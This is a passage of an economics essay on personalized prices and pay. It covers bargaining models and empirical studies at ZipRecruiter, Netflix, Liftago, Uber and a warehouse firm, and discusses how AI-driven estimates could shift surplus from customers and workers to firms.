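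Workers also rarely receive two job offers on the same day. *Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2002) models a labor market in which offers arrive one at a time. Employers make take-it-or-leave-it offers that depend on the worker's characteristics, and they can respond to an employee's outside offers.

An unemployed worker who would accept $10 gets $10 from the first firm that finds her, even if her work there is worth $20. If a second firm, where her work would be worth $12, then contacts her, her employer raises her pay to $12, and if a third contacts her, where it would be worth $17, her employer raises it to $17. A fourth firm, where her work would be worth $25, can hire her away for about $20, because that is the most her current employer could pay. An equally productive coworker whom no other firm has contacted still earns $10.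 Pay depends on each worker's history of outside offers, and the employer does not need to infer anyone's preferences to personalize it.

The raises benefit workers less than they appear to, because employers can pay lower starting wages in anticipation of them. Suppose someone would accept an average of $10 an hour over two years and knows that an offer of $17 will arrive after the first. She would take the job at $3 an hour for the first year. Minimum wages and uncertainty about future offers would keep the starting wage from falling that far, but in the pure model a worker who starts out unemployed expects no surplus over her whole career. She would be much better off if the two firms bid for her at the same time instead of a year apart.

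Evidence from one market suggests that employers do not tailor pay so closely. In *Bidding for Talent*, Roussille and Scuderi tested competing models of wage setting on a job platform for technology workers. They rejected models in which firms fit offers to each worker's outside options, in favor of one with nearly uniform markdowns averaging 19.5%. By the monopsony formula, that average implies an elasticity of about 4. These employers acted on the information they had, and the test does not show what they would do if software gave them reliable estimates of each candidate's alternatives.

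### Refusing an offer to hide a low reservation wage

An employer without good estimates could try to learn from a worker's answers. The halving search that finds a customer's limit in five offers works only if the person treats each offer as the last. Someone who expects more offers has to consider what her answer reveals.

Suppose an employer has a one-hour job for the same worker on each of ten days and makes her a new take-it-or-leave-it offer each morning. Her work is worth $20 a day to the employer. The least she would accept, her reservation wage, is either $10 or $16, and the employer considers the two equally likely. If there were only one day, the employer would offer $10, because an even chance of a $10 profit is worth $5 on average, while offering $16 would bring a certain profit of $4.

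If the job lasts ten days, offering $10 on the first day won't reveal the worker's reservation wage. If she accepts, the employer knows she will work for $10 and pays her that from then on. If the employer took a refusal as proof that she needs $16, it would pay her $16 for the other nine days. A worker who would accept $10 loses nothing by refusing the first offer, because a wage of $10 leaves her no surplus, and she would gain $6 a day afterwards. She therefore refuses, as a worker who needs $16 would.

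A higher first offer does not help, because the employer would have to pay $64 on the first day to compensate her for losing $54 of later gains, and a $16 worker would take that too. The employer's best plan is to pay $16 for nine days and offer $10 only on the last, when she has no future pay to protect. The employer then makes $41 on average, less than the $50 it would make if it could commit to ignoring her answers and offering $10 every day. If it knew her reservation wage from the start, it would make $70.

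Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analyzed this problem for a seller and a buyer who trade repeatedly. The buyer's valuation is private, but trade gradually reveals it, and the parties may be unable to commit not to take advantage of that. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, explain that a seller who can make no promises about future prices charges the lowest valuation the buyer could have in all but the last few rounds. Hart and Tirole proved this for two possible valuations, and Klaus Schmidt later extended it to any finite number. The equivalent for an employer is to pay every worker as if they had the highest reservation wage.

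Laffont and Tirole (1988) found similar behavior when the employer can't observe workers' ability. A worker who does well this year may face a harder target next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. In their model, no first-year incentive scheme gets each type of worker to behave differently from every other type, so the employer can never fully sort them by ability.

Even a limited promise can greatly increase the employer's profit. Suppose reservation wages are spread evenly between $10 and $20, a worker adds $20 each time they accept, and the employer will make 100 offers. If the employer could commit to offering $15 every time, it would make $250 on average. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who promises only never to raise the price after a purchase, which for an employer means never cutting pay after an acceptance. With that promise, their formula implies a profit of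 roughly $70. With no promise, total profit stays below a fixed amount however many offers the employer makes. An employer offering an ordinary salaried job comes fairly close to promising not to cut pay. A ride-hailing or delivery platform that prices each trip separately makes no such promise, so its workers have more reason to be careful about what they accept.

Strategic refusal protects workers only if, among other conditions, they expect enough future offers from the same firm. Suppose there is always a one-in-four chance of another offer after the current one. A $10 worker who pretends to need $16 then gains $2 in expected later pay, so the employer can offer $12 today. The $10 worker accepts and the $16 worker refuses, so the employer learns which is which by paying a $2 premium. This works as long as the chance of another offer is below one half. Above that, the employer would have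 to offer more than $16, and both kinds of worker would accept, so it couldn't tell them apart. Someone who needs money this week may behave as if the chance were low, because later pay does little to help with today's rent.

Strategic refusal also works only if the worker's own answers affect the employer's estimate of her reservation wage. If the employer can estimate that wage from her location, debts or job history, refusing an offer hides little. Refusal also hides little if the employer learns from thousands of similar people and sets pay for all of them by the general pattern, since one refusal barely changes the estimate. Devanur and colleagues cite a related result by Immorlica and others: a seller who must post a common price for many buyers can earn a constant fraction of what it would earn with full commitment, however many rounds they play. AI could therefore weaken strategic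 refusal by letting employers rely less on a worker's choices and more on other information about her.

Some workers may not think strategically at all. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) in effect assumes this by modeling gig workers who respond to each offer according to fixed preferences and do not try to influence later offers. In simulations based on ride-hailing data, fitting offers to those preferences improved the platform's results by 8% over simpler policies when drivers cared little about location and by 20% when they cared a lot. The gains shrank sharply when the platform treated all groups of workers alike. If drivers learned to turn down low offers, the platform's model of their preferences would become less accurate, and some of the gain would probably disappear.

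In principle, workers could do more than hide a low reservation wage. Kline points out that if they know the most an employer would pay, they should all commit to refusing anything less, and the employer would then have to pay it. A single worker's threat is rarely believable, because she would lose the job and the employer would hire someone else. Kline suggests that a credible threat would require some centralized bargaining.

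### Lower pay from automation

AI can also shift income away from workers by doing their work, even when pay isn't personalized. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model a competitive labor market in which no employer bases pay on a worker's reservation wage. As AI becomes more productive in their model, the wages of people it can replace, such as translators and customer service staff, still fall in absolute terms because these people compete with an ever cheaper substitute. The wages of workers needed to build AI rise faster than total output, and the wages of workers who neither build AI nor compete with it rise in line with output. If a monopolist produces the AI, it charges more and slows adoption, so replaceable workers lose less, but the economy also produces less.

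Automation changes how much surplus employers can take through wage discrimination. The table shows three possible effects of AI on the five workers. In the first, each worker's labor becomes less valuable to the employer. In the second, their labor stays as valuable to the employer, but jobs elsewhere get worse, so every reservation wage falls by $4. In the third, AI makes the workers more productive.

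| Case | Uniform wage | People hired at that wage | Profit, uniform wage | Worker surplus, uniform wage | Profit, perfect discrimination | Average pay, perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $14 | 3 | $18 | $6 | $30 | $14 |
| Each adds $15 instead of $20 | $12 | 2 | $6 | $2 | $9 | $12 |
| Reservation wages $4 lower | $12 | 4 | $32 | $12 | $50 | $10 |
| Each adds $30 instead of $20 | $18 | 5 | $60 | $20 | $80 | $14 |

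When automation makes the work itself less valuable, it cuts worker surplus under a uniform wage from $6 to $2, so perfect discrimination could take only the remaining $2. When workers' outside options get worse instead, the uniform wage falls from $14 to $12, but worker surplus doubles to $12, because surplus measures how much better the job is than the alternative, and the alternative has become worse. These workers are poorer than before and also have more to lose from an employer that knows their reservation wages.

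Personalized wages matter most when AI makes workers more productive. With a uniform wage, the employer raises pay from $14 to $18 to attract all five people, so they share in the gains. A perfectly discriminating employer keeps average pay at $14 however productive they become, because a worker's productivity does not affect the least she would accept. Her pay rises only if another employer can use the same technology and bids for her. A legal floor on pay would also limit how little the employer could pay. In the ride-hailing model in *Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019), such a floor leads the platform to hire more drivers.

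## Experiments with personalized prices

Ordinary sales records don't reliably show the most each customer would pay. Firms often raise prices when demand is strong, so high prices and high sales can coincide even though each customer would buy less at a higher price. Assigning prices at random solves this problem, because the people who see a high price then differ only by chance from those who see a low one.

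In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) describe two such experiments, which they ran in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a website that matches job seekers with employers. ZipRecruiter charged employers a monthly subscription and was free for job seekers. The experiments covered employers who were new customers and had one to three jobs to fill, most with fewer than 50 employees. The standard price for these employers was $99 a month.

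### Ten random prices at ZipRecruiter

In the first experiment, 7,867 businesses reached the payment page over about a month, and each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. The share that subscribed was 24% at $99, 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Serving an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue was a good measure of profit. Revenue per prospective customer was highest at $399, the top price in the test, which suggested that ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little.

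Before seeing a price, each business had filled in a form about itself and the job. Dubé and Misra used 12 of the answers, including the state, the type of company, the job category and the benefits on offer, and turned them into 133 yes-or-no variables. They then estimated the probability that a business would subscribe at a price *p*:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*bp* − *a*))

Here *a* measures how attractive the service is to a business with those features, and *b* measures how quickly the business's interest falls as the price rises. Each of the 133 variables can affect both numbers, which gives 266 possible effects, enough that a model could fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, Dubé and Misra used a machine-learning method called LASSO, which drops variables that add too little to the fit. They repeated the estimate 100 times with different weights on the data to measure its uncertainty.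 They then chose the price with the highest expected revenue for each business.

The table shows the model's predictions for the businesses in the first experiment. The last column is the share of surplus captured, calculated from Dubé and Misra's estimate that personalized prices without a cap would earn 30% of what perfect price discrimination would. That estimate implies possible gains from trade of about $155 per prospective customer.

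| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue per prospective customer | Share of surplus captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | $25.09 | 16% |
| Best uniform price | $327 | $39.01 | 25% |
| Personalized, with a $499 cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | 27% |
| Personalized, no cap | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | 30% |

Personalized prices without a cap would earn 86% more than the old price. A single price of $327 would raise revenue by 55%, and personalization would raise it another 19% from there. Learning the right uniform price therefore accounts for 65% of the dollar gain, and personalizing it accounts for the rest.

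Even the 35% figure is partly guesswork, because about a quarter of the personalized prices were above $399, where the experiment had no data. ZipRecruiter's managers were also unlikely to consider charging more than $499. When capped at $499, personalized prices earn 8% more than the best uniform price, and switching to that uniform price accounts for 81% of the total improvement.

The second experiment tested these predictions on 5,315 new businesses over three weeks. ZipRecruiter randomly offered them $99, $249 or a personalized price of up to $499. The managers preferred $249 to $327 because other firms in the industry charged similar prices and the model predicted that the lower price would reduce profit only a little. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices. The model had predicted $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05.

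Personalized prices earned 10% more than the $249 price in practice, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the gain from raising the uniform price. If the two policies were equally profitable, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there until at least 2021.

### How most customers can pay less while customers as a group lose

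Without a cap, 63% of the businesses would pay less with personalized prices than at $327. But consumer surplus would fall by 25%, from $95.22 to $71.41 per prospective customer.

The reductions are small compared with the increases. The lowest personalized price is $126, so no business can save more than $201 a month, and at the median price of $277 the saving is $50. Some businesses would face increases of hundreds or thousands of dollars. If six out of ten customers each save $50 and the other four each pay $200 more, most of them are better off, but the ten together pay $500 more.

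Customers lose about three times as much as ZipRecruiter gains. The difference comes from businesses that would have subscribed at $327 but refuse a higher price. The share of businesses that subscribe is about 12% with or without personalized prices, so lower prices bring in roughly as many customers as higher prices drive out, but the new customers value the service less than the ones who leave.

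With prices capped at $499, consumer surplus is only 2% lower than at the best uniform price, so nearly all of the 25% loss comes from prices above $499, which ZipRecruiter was unlikely to charge. Estimates of the loss without a cap also depend on guesses about how businesses would respond to prices far above $399. Dubé and Misra put the loss at less than 1% in the first version of their working paper, in 2017, and at 23% by the 2021 revision.

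The 2021 revision also finds that consumer surplus would be 47% lower with personalized prices than with the original $99 price. Every personalized price in the first experiment's results is above $99, so none of those businesses would pay less than before. The comparison with $327, the best uniform price, isolates the effect of personalization by assuming that ZipRecruiter would have found that price anyway. If a firm needs AI to find its best uniform price, customers can lose a great deal without any personalization.

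The losses were uneven. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to get a lower price, while employers that offered generous benefits usually got a higher one. Dubé and Misra therefore also tried measures of welfare that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Personalized prices without a cap leave customers 1% better off than the best uniform price by one of these measures, and 39% better off by another.

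### Why ZipRecruiter captured only 30%

ZipRecruiter would have captured only 30% of the possible surplus, even though its low costs should have made it easier to get close to perfect price discrimination. Customers would have kept 46%, and the other 24% would have been lost because some businesses didn't subscribe.

The main obstacle was that the answers on the form predicted only part of what a business would pay. The model treats the rest as random. Some of it may reflect facts that ZipRecruiter didn't know, such as how urgently a business needed to hire, and a firm with richer data might predict that part. (A later section covers whether language models can infer such facts from what people write.) Dubé and Misra doubt that any firm could predict all of it, since shoppers switch brands in ways that even their full purchase history doesn't predict.

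A more powerful algorithm made little difference. When Dubé and Misra replaced LASSO with deep neural networks, the distribution of personalized prices changed somewhat, but the typical price and the effects on consumers were similar. The data covered fewer than 8,000 businesses and consisted mostly of yes-or-no answers, so a better algorithm could extract little more from them.

Dubé and Misra also used the data to check the theorem of Bergemann and colleagues that some ways of grouping buyers benefit consumers. They sorted the form's answers into six categories and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. All 62 were more profitable than a uniform price and left consumers with less surplus. The best combination for consumers used only the type of employment and the number of jobs, and it preserved 87% of their surplus. But using more data sometimes helped consumers. Prices based only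 on job benefits left them with almost $1 less per prospective customer than prices that also took account of the type of company and the number of jobs.

### Browsing and purchase histories

Shiller (2020) estimated how much Netflix could have gained by personalizing its subscription prices with different kinds of data. Its profit would have risen by 0.25% if it used only demographic information, such as age and income, and by 12.99% if it used web-browsing histories.

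The working paper *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) describes the method in detail and gives slightly different estimates of 0.30% and 14.55%. The data cover 61,312 computer users in 2006, when Netflix rented DVDs by mail, and record their visits to 4,788 websites. Visits to movie sites such as IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes predicted a subscription, as did visits to Amazon and Wikipedia. Customers would have trouble gaming prices that depend on thousands of such habits, and few would change how they use the internet to get a cheaper subscription.

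These results come from a simulation. Netflix charged everyone the same prices, which didn't change during the period, so the data show who subscribed but not how anyone would have responded to a different price. Shiller filled this gap by assuming that Netflix had already chosen its most profitable markup. Such an assumption can be very wrong, as it would have been for ZipRecruiter, whose price was less than a third of the most profitable one. But Shiller also checked a case in which Netflix's most profitable prices were twice the actual ones, and the percentage gain was about the same.

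The 14.55% gain also looks larger than it is because the working paper measures it against profit after fixed costs, which was only about $65 million. Measured against the roughly $370 million Netflix earned before fixed costs, the gain is about 2.6%. Most price changes would also be small. The median customer would get a 4% discount, and only about one in 100 would pay at least 17% more, though the highest price would be 63% above the standard one. Total consumer surplus would fall by 1.79%, compared with 100% under perfect price discrimination.

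Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2023), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, also found that behavior predicts more than demographics. They used a consumer panel's purchase records and corrected for the fact that the prices were not random. The 2022 version reports that purchase histories greatly increased the profit from personalized prices, while demographic information had only a small effect.

The choice of method also mattered. Personalized prices from machine-learning methods changed profit by between −30.7% and +14.9% compared with giving everyone the same coupon. A more traditional statistical model, which estimates each household's preferences partly from those of other households, raised profit by 13% to 16.7%. The methods that fit new data best were not the most profitable. One possible reason is that a model can accurately predict who will buy at the usual price but be wrong about how many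 customers would leave if the price rose. A firm that judges its pricing software only by predictive accuracy could therefore lose money.

### Cab rides in Prague

In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) used cab riders' past choices to estimate what each would pay. Their data covered 1.9 million requests on Liftago, a Prague app on which drivers bid for each trip and the rider picks an offer. A typical rider had to choose between a cheaper car and one that would arrive sooner, which let the researchers estimate how much each rider cared about price and about waiting.

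They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set prices itself instead of letting drivers bid and taking a 10% commission. Uniform prices depend on drivers' costs but not on who the rider is, while personalized prices also depend on the rider's estimated preferences. The table covers evening trips on the busiest route.

| Pricing | Platform's profit | Drivers' profit | Riders' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
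| Drivers bid, platform keeps 10% | $0.42 million | $1.09 million | $1.11 million |
| Platform sets uniform prices | $1.17 million | $0.26 million | $0.74 million |
| Platform sets personalized prices | $1.26 million | $0.29 million | $0.72 million |

As at ZipRecruiter, most of the extra profit does not come from personal data. Liftago would get 89% of the increase just by taking control of prices. That step would also cause 96% of riders' losses and cut drivers' profit by three-quarters. Personalization would then raise the platform's profit by another 7.8% and lower riders' surplus by 2.3%. Compared with uniform prices, 62.5% of riders would be better off, but the riders who care least about both price and waiting would lose about half their surplus.

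Riders, drivers and Liftago share gains of $2.62 million from these trips under the existing system, so the possible gains are at least that large. Liftago would therefore capture at most 48% of the possible gains with personalized prices and at most 45% with uniform ones.

Buchholz and colleagues also simulated charging more for cars that arrive sooner, regardless of who the rider is. This raised profit by only 0.7% compared with uniform prices, but it left riders 1.7% better off. This is second-degree price discrimination, in which riders in a hurry identify themselves by choosing the faster car.

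### Randomized discounts

Retailers often personalize discounts instead of prices. *DISCO* (2024) describes a system that chooses which discount code each customer of the online fashion retailer ASOS receives. In a large trial, ASOS randomly divided its customers into two groups. One group got the codes the system chose for them, and the other got the same mix of codes handed out at random.

The system raised revenue by 1.12%, and revenue minus the cost of the campaign by 1.23%. Compared with the older practice of giving everyone the same discount, the gains were 3.56% and 4.10%. Both groups in the trial got the same mix of discounts, so the 1.23% gain came from choosing who got which code. Much of the larger gain probably came from varying the discounts at all. ASOS kept the underlying averages confidential, so the share of surplus it captured is unknown.

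*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports a trial that compared a retailer's existing discount algorithm with a new one. The new algorithm made a separate prediction for each customer and accounted for the discounts that customer had come to expect. It sent 12% more of the smallest coupons (12% off), and revenue from purchases using them tripled. It also sent 3% more coupons for 20% off, and revenue from those rose 20.5%.

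The paper interprets this as evidence that the algorithm gave small discounts to people who would have bought anyway and larger ones to people who needed a bargain. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, since they don't show what customers would have done without a coupon.

### Rivals, time and customers who notice

Each of these studies covers one seller, and sellers that work with researchers may be unusual. ZipRecruiter agreed to the experiments because it was already reconsidering its prices, which may be why a better uniform price helped it so much. Its customers were also businesses, which are more used to paying different prices for the same thing than shoppers are.

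The experiments were short as well. Dubé and Misra followed the first group of subscribers for four months, after which 38% of those who subscribed at $99 were still paying, compared with 25% at $399. Taking later revenue into account lowers their estimate of the best uniform price from $327 to $261. No similar figures exist for how customers respond to years of personalized prices, when they could learn what raises or lowers their price. In the coupon trial, for example, people who had used more coupons in the past seemed likely to get better ones later, which gives regular customers a reason to wait for a coupon.

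A business could also have lied on ZipRecruiter's form to get a lower price. Dubé and Misra consider this unlikely for three reasons. ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, so few customers would have known that they varied. False answers would have brought in less suitable applicants. And with 133 variables, it was hard to work out which answers would lower the price. The first and third reasons would be weaker if customers had AI agents that could request and compare many quotes.

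The profit estimates don't account for how rivals might respond. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response, because the experiments mostly raised prices and so gave competitors no reason to start a price war. But if competitors also personalized their prices, the theory of Thisse and Vives suggests that profits could fall. Measuring the effect of that competition requires an experiment that varies prices at more than one firm. *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* (Dubé, Fang and colleagues, 2016) describes one at two rival movie theaters, which offered people different ticket prices based on their location and past behavior.

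Finally, ZipRecruiter's customers each saw only their own price. Dubé and Misra warn that customers who consider personalized prices unfair may become more sensitive to price in the long run, which would make personalized pricing less profitable. They expect this to be a bigger problem for consumer goods, where price differences are easier to notice, as they were in the price tests on the grocery delivery service Instacart.

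## Experiments on what workers will accept

An employer can learn what workers would accept by varying pay offers at random, much as ZipRecruiter varied prices to learn what customers would pay. If a 10% pay cut drives away 20% of the workers, the other 80% each had a surplus of at least 10% of their pay. Economists summarize this as a labor supply elasticity, which is 2 in this example. Measured elasticities range from about 0.1 to well above 10, so some workers have far more to lose from personalized pay than others.

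### Workers who barely respond to pay

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where employers, or "requesters", post short online tasks. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) finds that a requester that cut its pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its labor, an elasticity of about 0.1, even though workers can switch requesters in seconds.

Part of the evidence comes from five experiments that randomized payments. The rest comes from a large collection of ordinary tasks, where pay was not random and harder tasks may have paid more. Dube and colleagues analyzed these tasks with double machine learning. One model predicts a task's pay from its characteristics, another predicts how readily workers take it, and the estimate uses only the variation in pay and uptake that the models don't predict. Differences between tasks that the models don't account for could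 still bias this estimate, but the experiments avoid that problem and gave a similar answer.

Under the monopsony formula, the most profitable wage at an elasticity of 0.1 is 9% of the value the last worker adds. A task worth 11 cents to the requester would pay 1 cent. Actual requesters may pay more, for example to get careful work.

If the elasticity were 0.1 at every wage, a requester who paid everyone the same wage could capture 79% of the possible gains from trade. Workers would keep 7%, and 14% would be lost. When workers barely respond to pay, an employer can therefore take most of the surplus without knowing anything about them individually. Like the earlier shares based on a constant elasticity, these are only illustrative.

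### Reservation wages that change by the hour

A reservation wage is hard to predict if it keeps changing. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much it changes for Uber drivers, using records of their hourly earnings and when they drove. A driver's choices about whether to work at many rates of pay show the least she will usually accept at each time of the week and how often she departs from that pattern.

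Chen and colleagues conclude that drivers get more than twice the surplus they would get from less flexible work. If drivers had to work inflexible hours at the same pay, they would work less than a third as many hours.

To see where this surplus comes from, suppose a driver has 40 hours available in a week, her reservation wage is spread evenly between $10 and $26 an hour across those hours, and driving pays $20 an hour. She drives for the 25 hours in which she would accept $20 or less, and gains an average of $5 an hour, or $125 in total. If she had to work all 40 hours or none, she would gain only $80, because her reservation wage is above $20 in the other 15 hours.

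The same variation makes it harder for a platform to take her surplus. Say her driving adds $30 an hour to the platform's revenue. If the platform knows that her reservation wage averages $18 and how widely it varies, but not what it is in a given hour, its best offer is always $20, which captures 52% of the possible gains. If it could place each hour in the right $4 band ($10 to $14, $14 to $18 and so on), it would offer the top of the band, capture 83% and leave her a surplus of $2 an hour. Most of that improvement depends on knowing her circumstances at that moment. A platform can see her location and the time of day, but it can only guess at things like whether she is tired or has a bill due tomorrow.

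Hourly changes in a driver's limit also make the halving search less reliable. But they give her less reason to refuse low offers strategically, because accepting $12 on a quiet Tuesday reveals little about what she would need on Friday.

In a follow-up, Chevalier, Rossi and Chen estimate the average and variability of each driver's reservation wage. They use an empirical Bayes model, which starts from the pattern among all drivers and adjusts it to fit each driver's own record. Uber provided the data, so a platform already has the records it would need to do the same.

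### Drivers with and without another app

Outside options matter as much as personal circumstances. *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018) reports an experiment in which Uber offered randomly chosen drivers in Boston and Houston a week without its commission, normally 20% to 28% of their trip receipts. Without the commission, drivers earned 25% to 39% more per hour, while riders' prices stayed the same.

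Some of the drivers couldn't work for Lyft, Uber's main competitor. Lyft did not operate in Houston during the first experiment there, and in Boston it required a car from 2004 or later, while Uber accepted cars from 2001 or later. For every 10% increase in pay, drivers without access to Lyft worked 8% more hours for Uber, and drivers with access worked 12.8% more. The difference is probably hours that drivers would otherwise have worked for Lyft.

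These estimates are imprecise and partly compare drivers in different cities. Caldwell and Oehlsen therefore also studied an Uber promotion in a single large city, which paid bonuses to drivers who completed a set number of trips. The gaps were similar. A 10% increase in pay led men to work 10% more if they had no access to Lyft and almost 14% more if they did. For women, the figures were 8% and nearly 12%.

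In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, a later version of the research, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) estimate that access to one competing platform nearly doubles the elasticity and cuts the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%. If an hour of driving adds $40 to Uber's revenue, the most profitable pay would be $12.80 for drivers with no alternative and $20 for drivers with one. Uber could tell many of these drivers apart without AI by looking up the age of their cars. During the experiments, its commission varied with the city and with when the driver had joined, not with whether the driver had an alternative.

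In 1933 the economist Joan Robinson argued that employers can pay women less because women are less willing to leave. Caldwell and Oehlsen also tested this explanation of the gender pay gap. In Houston before Lyft arrived, a 10% pay rise led women to work 7% more hours and men 3% more. Access to Lyft then raised both responses by about the same amount. A platform that set pay by how much drivers' hours respond to it would therefore have no reason to pay women less, and in a city without a competitor it would pay men less. Caldwell and Oehlsen caution that women may be slower to leave jobs with fixed hours or a long commute.

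Websites where freelancers bid for jobs can observe bidders' outside options directly, because they can count the applicants for every job. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, reason that a bidder who sees few applicants for similar jobs expects to find other work and so has less incentive to bid low.

Drivers' refusals were a poor guide to the lowest pay they would accept. About 40% of the drivers never signed up for the week without commission, although it could only have raised their pay. Caldwell and Oehlsen suggest that many ignored the message or didn't want to take part in research. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall offered Uber drivers a deal like a taxi lease, with a fixed payment instead of commission. Many drivers who would have earned more under the deal declined it. A platform that interpreted every refusal as a demand for more money would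 overestimate how much it had to pay these drivers.

### A raise that paid for itself

Paying workers more than the least they would accept can be more profitable, because pay can also affect how well they work. In *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) study a Fortune 500 company that introduced a minimum base wage of $15 an hour. Half of its warehouses already paid that much. The others raised everyone's pay by between 50 cents and $2 an hour, depending on how far below $15 they started.

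Emanuel and Harrington compared changes at warehouses that got larger and smaller raises. The raises were not random, but senior executives chose the policy for the whole company without consulting regional managers, and before the change the two sets of warehouses had followed similar trends. A $1 raise, or 5.5% of average pay, had the following effects:

- Monthly departures fell by 4.1 per 100 workers, from 8.4.
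- The chance that a worker would miss a shift without an approved excuse fell by 18.6%.
- The number of boxes moved per hour of work rose by 5.7%.

The increase in productivity alone roughly covered the cost of the $1 raise. At $18.02 an hour and six boxes an hour, the firm pays $3.00 in wages per box. After the raise and a 5.7% increase in output, it still pays $3.00 per box, and it has fewer people to replace.

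By the usual measure, these workers had little surplus to lose. A 1% raise reduced departures by 8.7%. Emanuel and Harrington assume that higher pay helps recruitment as much as retention, which doubles the figure to a labor supply elasticity of about 17. That implies a markdown of only 5%, with a margin of error from 1% to 10%. The table compares this estimate with the others. Its last three columns assume that the elasticity is the same at every wage, that the employer pays the most profitable uniform wage and that pay has no effect on productivity.

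| Workers | Elasticity | Markdown | Employer's share of possible gains | Workers' share | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Uber drivers without a competing platform | 0.5 | 68% | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Uber drivers with a competing platform | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Warehouse workers | 17 | 5% | 38% | 36% | 26% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Mechanical Turk figure measures responses to the pay for a task, the Uber figures to temporary raises, and the warehouse figure to a lasting raise. Drivers may work more in a well-paid week and rest in the next, which makes them look more responsive than they would be to a permanent change. But people also need time to find another job, so early responses can understate later ones. In the warehouses, the effect on departures kept growing throughout the year of data.

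The effect of pay on productivity can be added to the monopsony formula. If ε is the labor supply elasticity and *e* is the percentage change in a worker's productivity when pay rises by 1%, the most profitable wage is:

*w* = MRP × (ε + *e*) / (1 + ε)

When *e* is zero, this is the ordinary formula. When *e* is 1, as it was in the warehouses, the wage equals what the worker adds and the markdown disappears, however low ε is. A partial effect still shrinks the markdown, so an employer facing an elasticity of 1 would pay 75% of what a worker adds if *e* were 0.5, compared with 50% if pay did not affect productivity.

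Part of the improvement came from changes in who worked there, since better pay attracts and keeps different people, and the rest came from workers changing their behavior. About half of the fall in absences remained when Emanuel and Harrington followed the same individuals over time. In separate data from a staffing agency, the same worker tended to get better ratings in jobs that paid her more.

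The minimum wage took effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have made workers unusually responsive to pay. However, a $2 raise at one of the company's warehouses before the pandemic had similar effects. A more basic limit is that the company raised its pay relative to other local employers. If every warehouse raised pay, a worker who lost her job could get another that paid as well, so the raise would give her less reason to work hard unless unemployment rose.

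Other research mostly finds the same, with smaller or less lasting effects. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico found that a higher minimum wage made salespeople at a large American department store chain more productive, which offset much, but not all, of the extra cost. In studies of farm work that Emanuel and Harrington cite, a higher minimum wage increased the output of tomato pickers in Florida, reduced that of strawberry pickers in California, and raised that of tea harvesters in India only temporarily. When a sales firm cut commissions in one division, turnover rose, especially among the more productive workers. An employer that tries to find the least its staff will accept may therefore lose its best workers.

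### Paying co-workers different amounts

Everyone in an affected warehouse got the same raise, so that study does not show how people react when a colleague earns more. Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani tested this in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India. In some teams, everyone received the same daily wage. In others, pay depended on each person's initial productivity. The researchers could compare people who earned the same wage but whose teammates earned either the same or more.

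For a given wage, unequal pay reduced attendance by 18 percentage points and output by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies). But it had no detectable effect when workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

Personalized pay would often fail that test. A worker who earns less because she has no car, or has debts that make her accept low offers, produces as much as the colleague beside her. If she found out about the gap, she could not explain it by a difference in output. An employer might avoid the reaction by presenting the gap as a reward for performance, which colleagues could not easily check in jobs where individual output is hard to see.

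### When these costs would protect workers

A worker paid exactly her reservation wage, the least she would accept, loses nothing if she is fired, so her employer would need some other way to get her to work hard. Suppose slacking off is worth $2 an hour to a worker, and her employer has a 10% chance of catching and firing her if she does it for a week. If she would otherwise stay for 50 weeks, she has reason to work hard as long as the job pays at least 40 cents an hour more than her reservation wage. If she expects to stay for only two weeks, she would need an extra $10 an hour, which few employers would pay.

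Closer monitoring reduces the surplus an employer has to leave workers. If software raised the chance of catching her to 50%, the extra pay she needs in the 50-week job would fall from 40 cents to 8 cents. Workers in the warehouses Emanuel and Harrington studied were hard to monitor this way. A worker who moves boxes quickly but knocks others out of place slows down her colleagues, and the company did not systematically track individual productivity. If AI could trace such delays to individuals, an employer could cut pay closer to the reservation wage without losing as much effort, though workers could still leave for a better offer.

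These costs should restrain personalized pay most in long-term jobs where co-workers know each other's pay and careful work is hard to measure. Nursing and skilled maintenance probably fit. A firm could still personalize pay in such jobs, for example by offering raises only to people who seem likely to leave. This would cost less than a general raise, but the firm would lose any extra effort that a raise would have encouraged in the others, and they might resent the difference.

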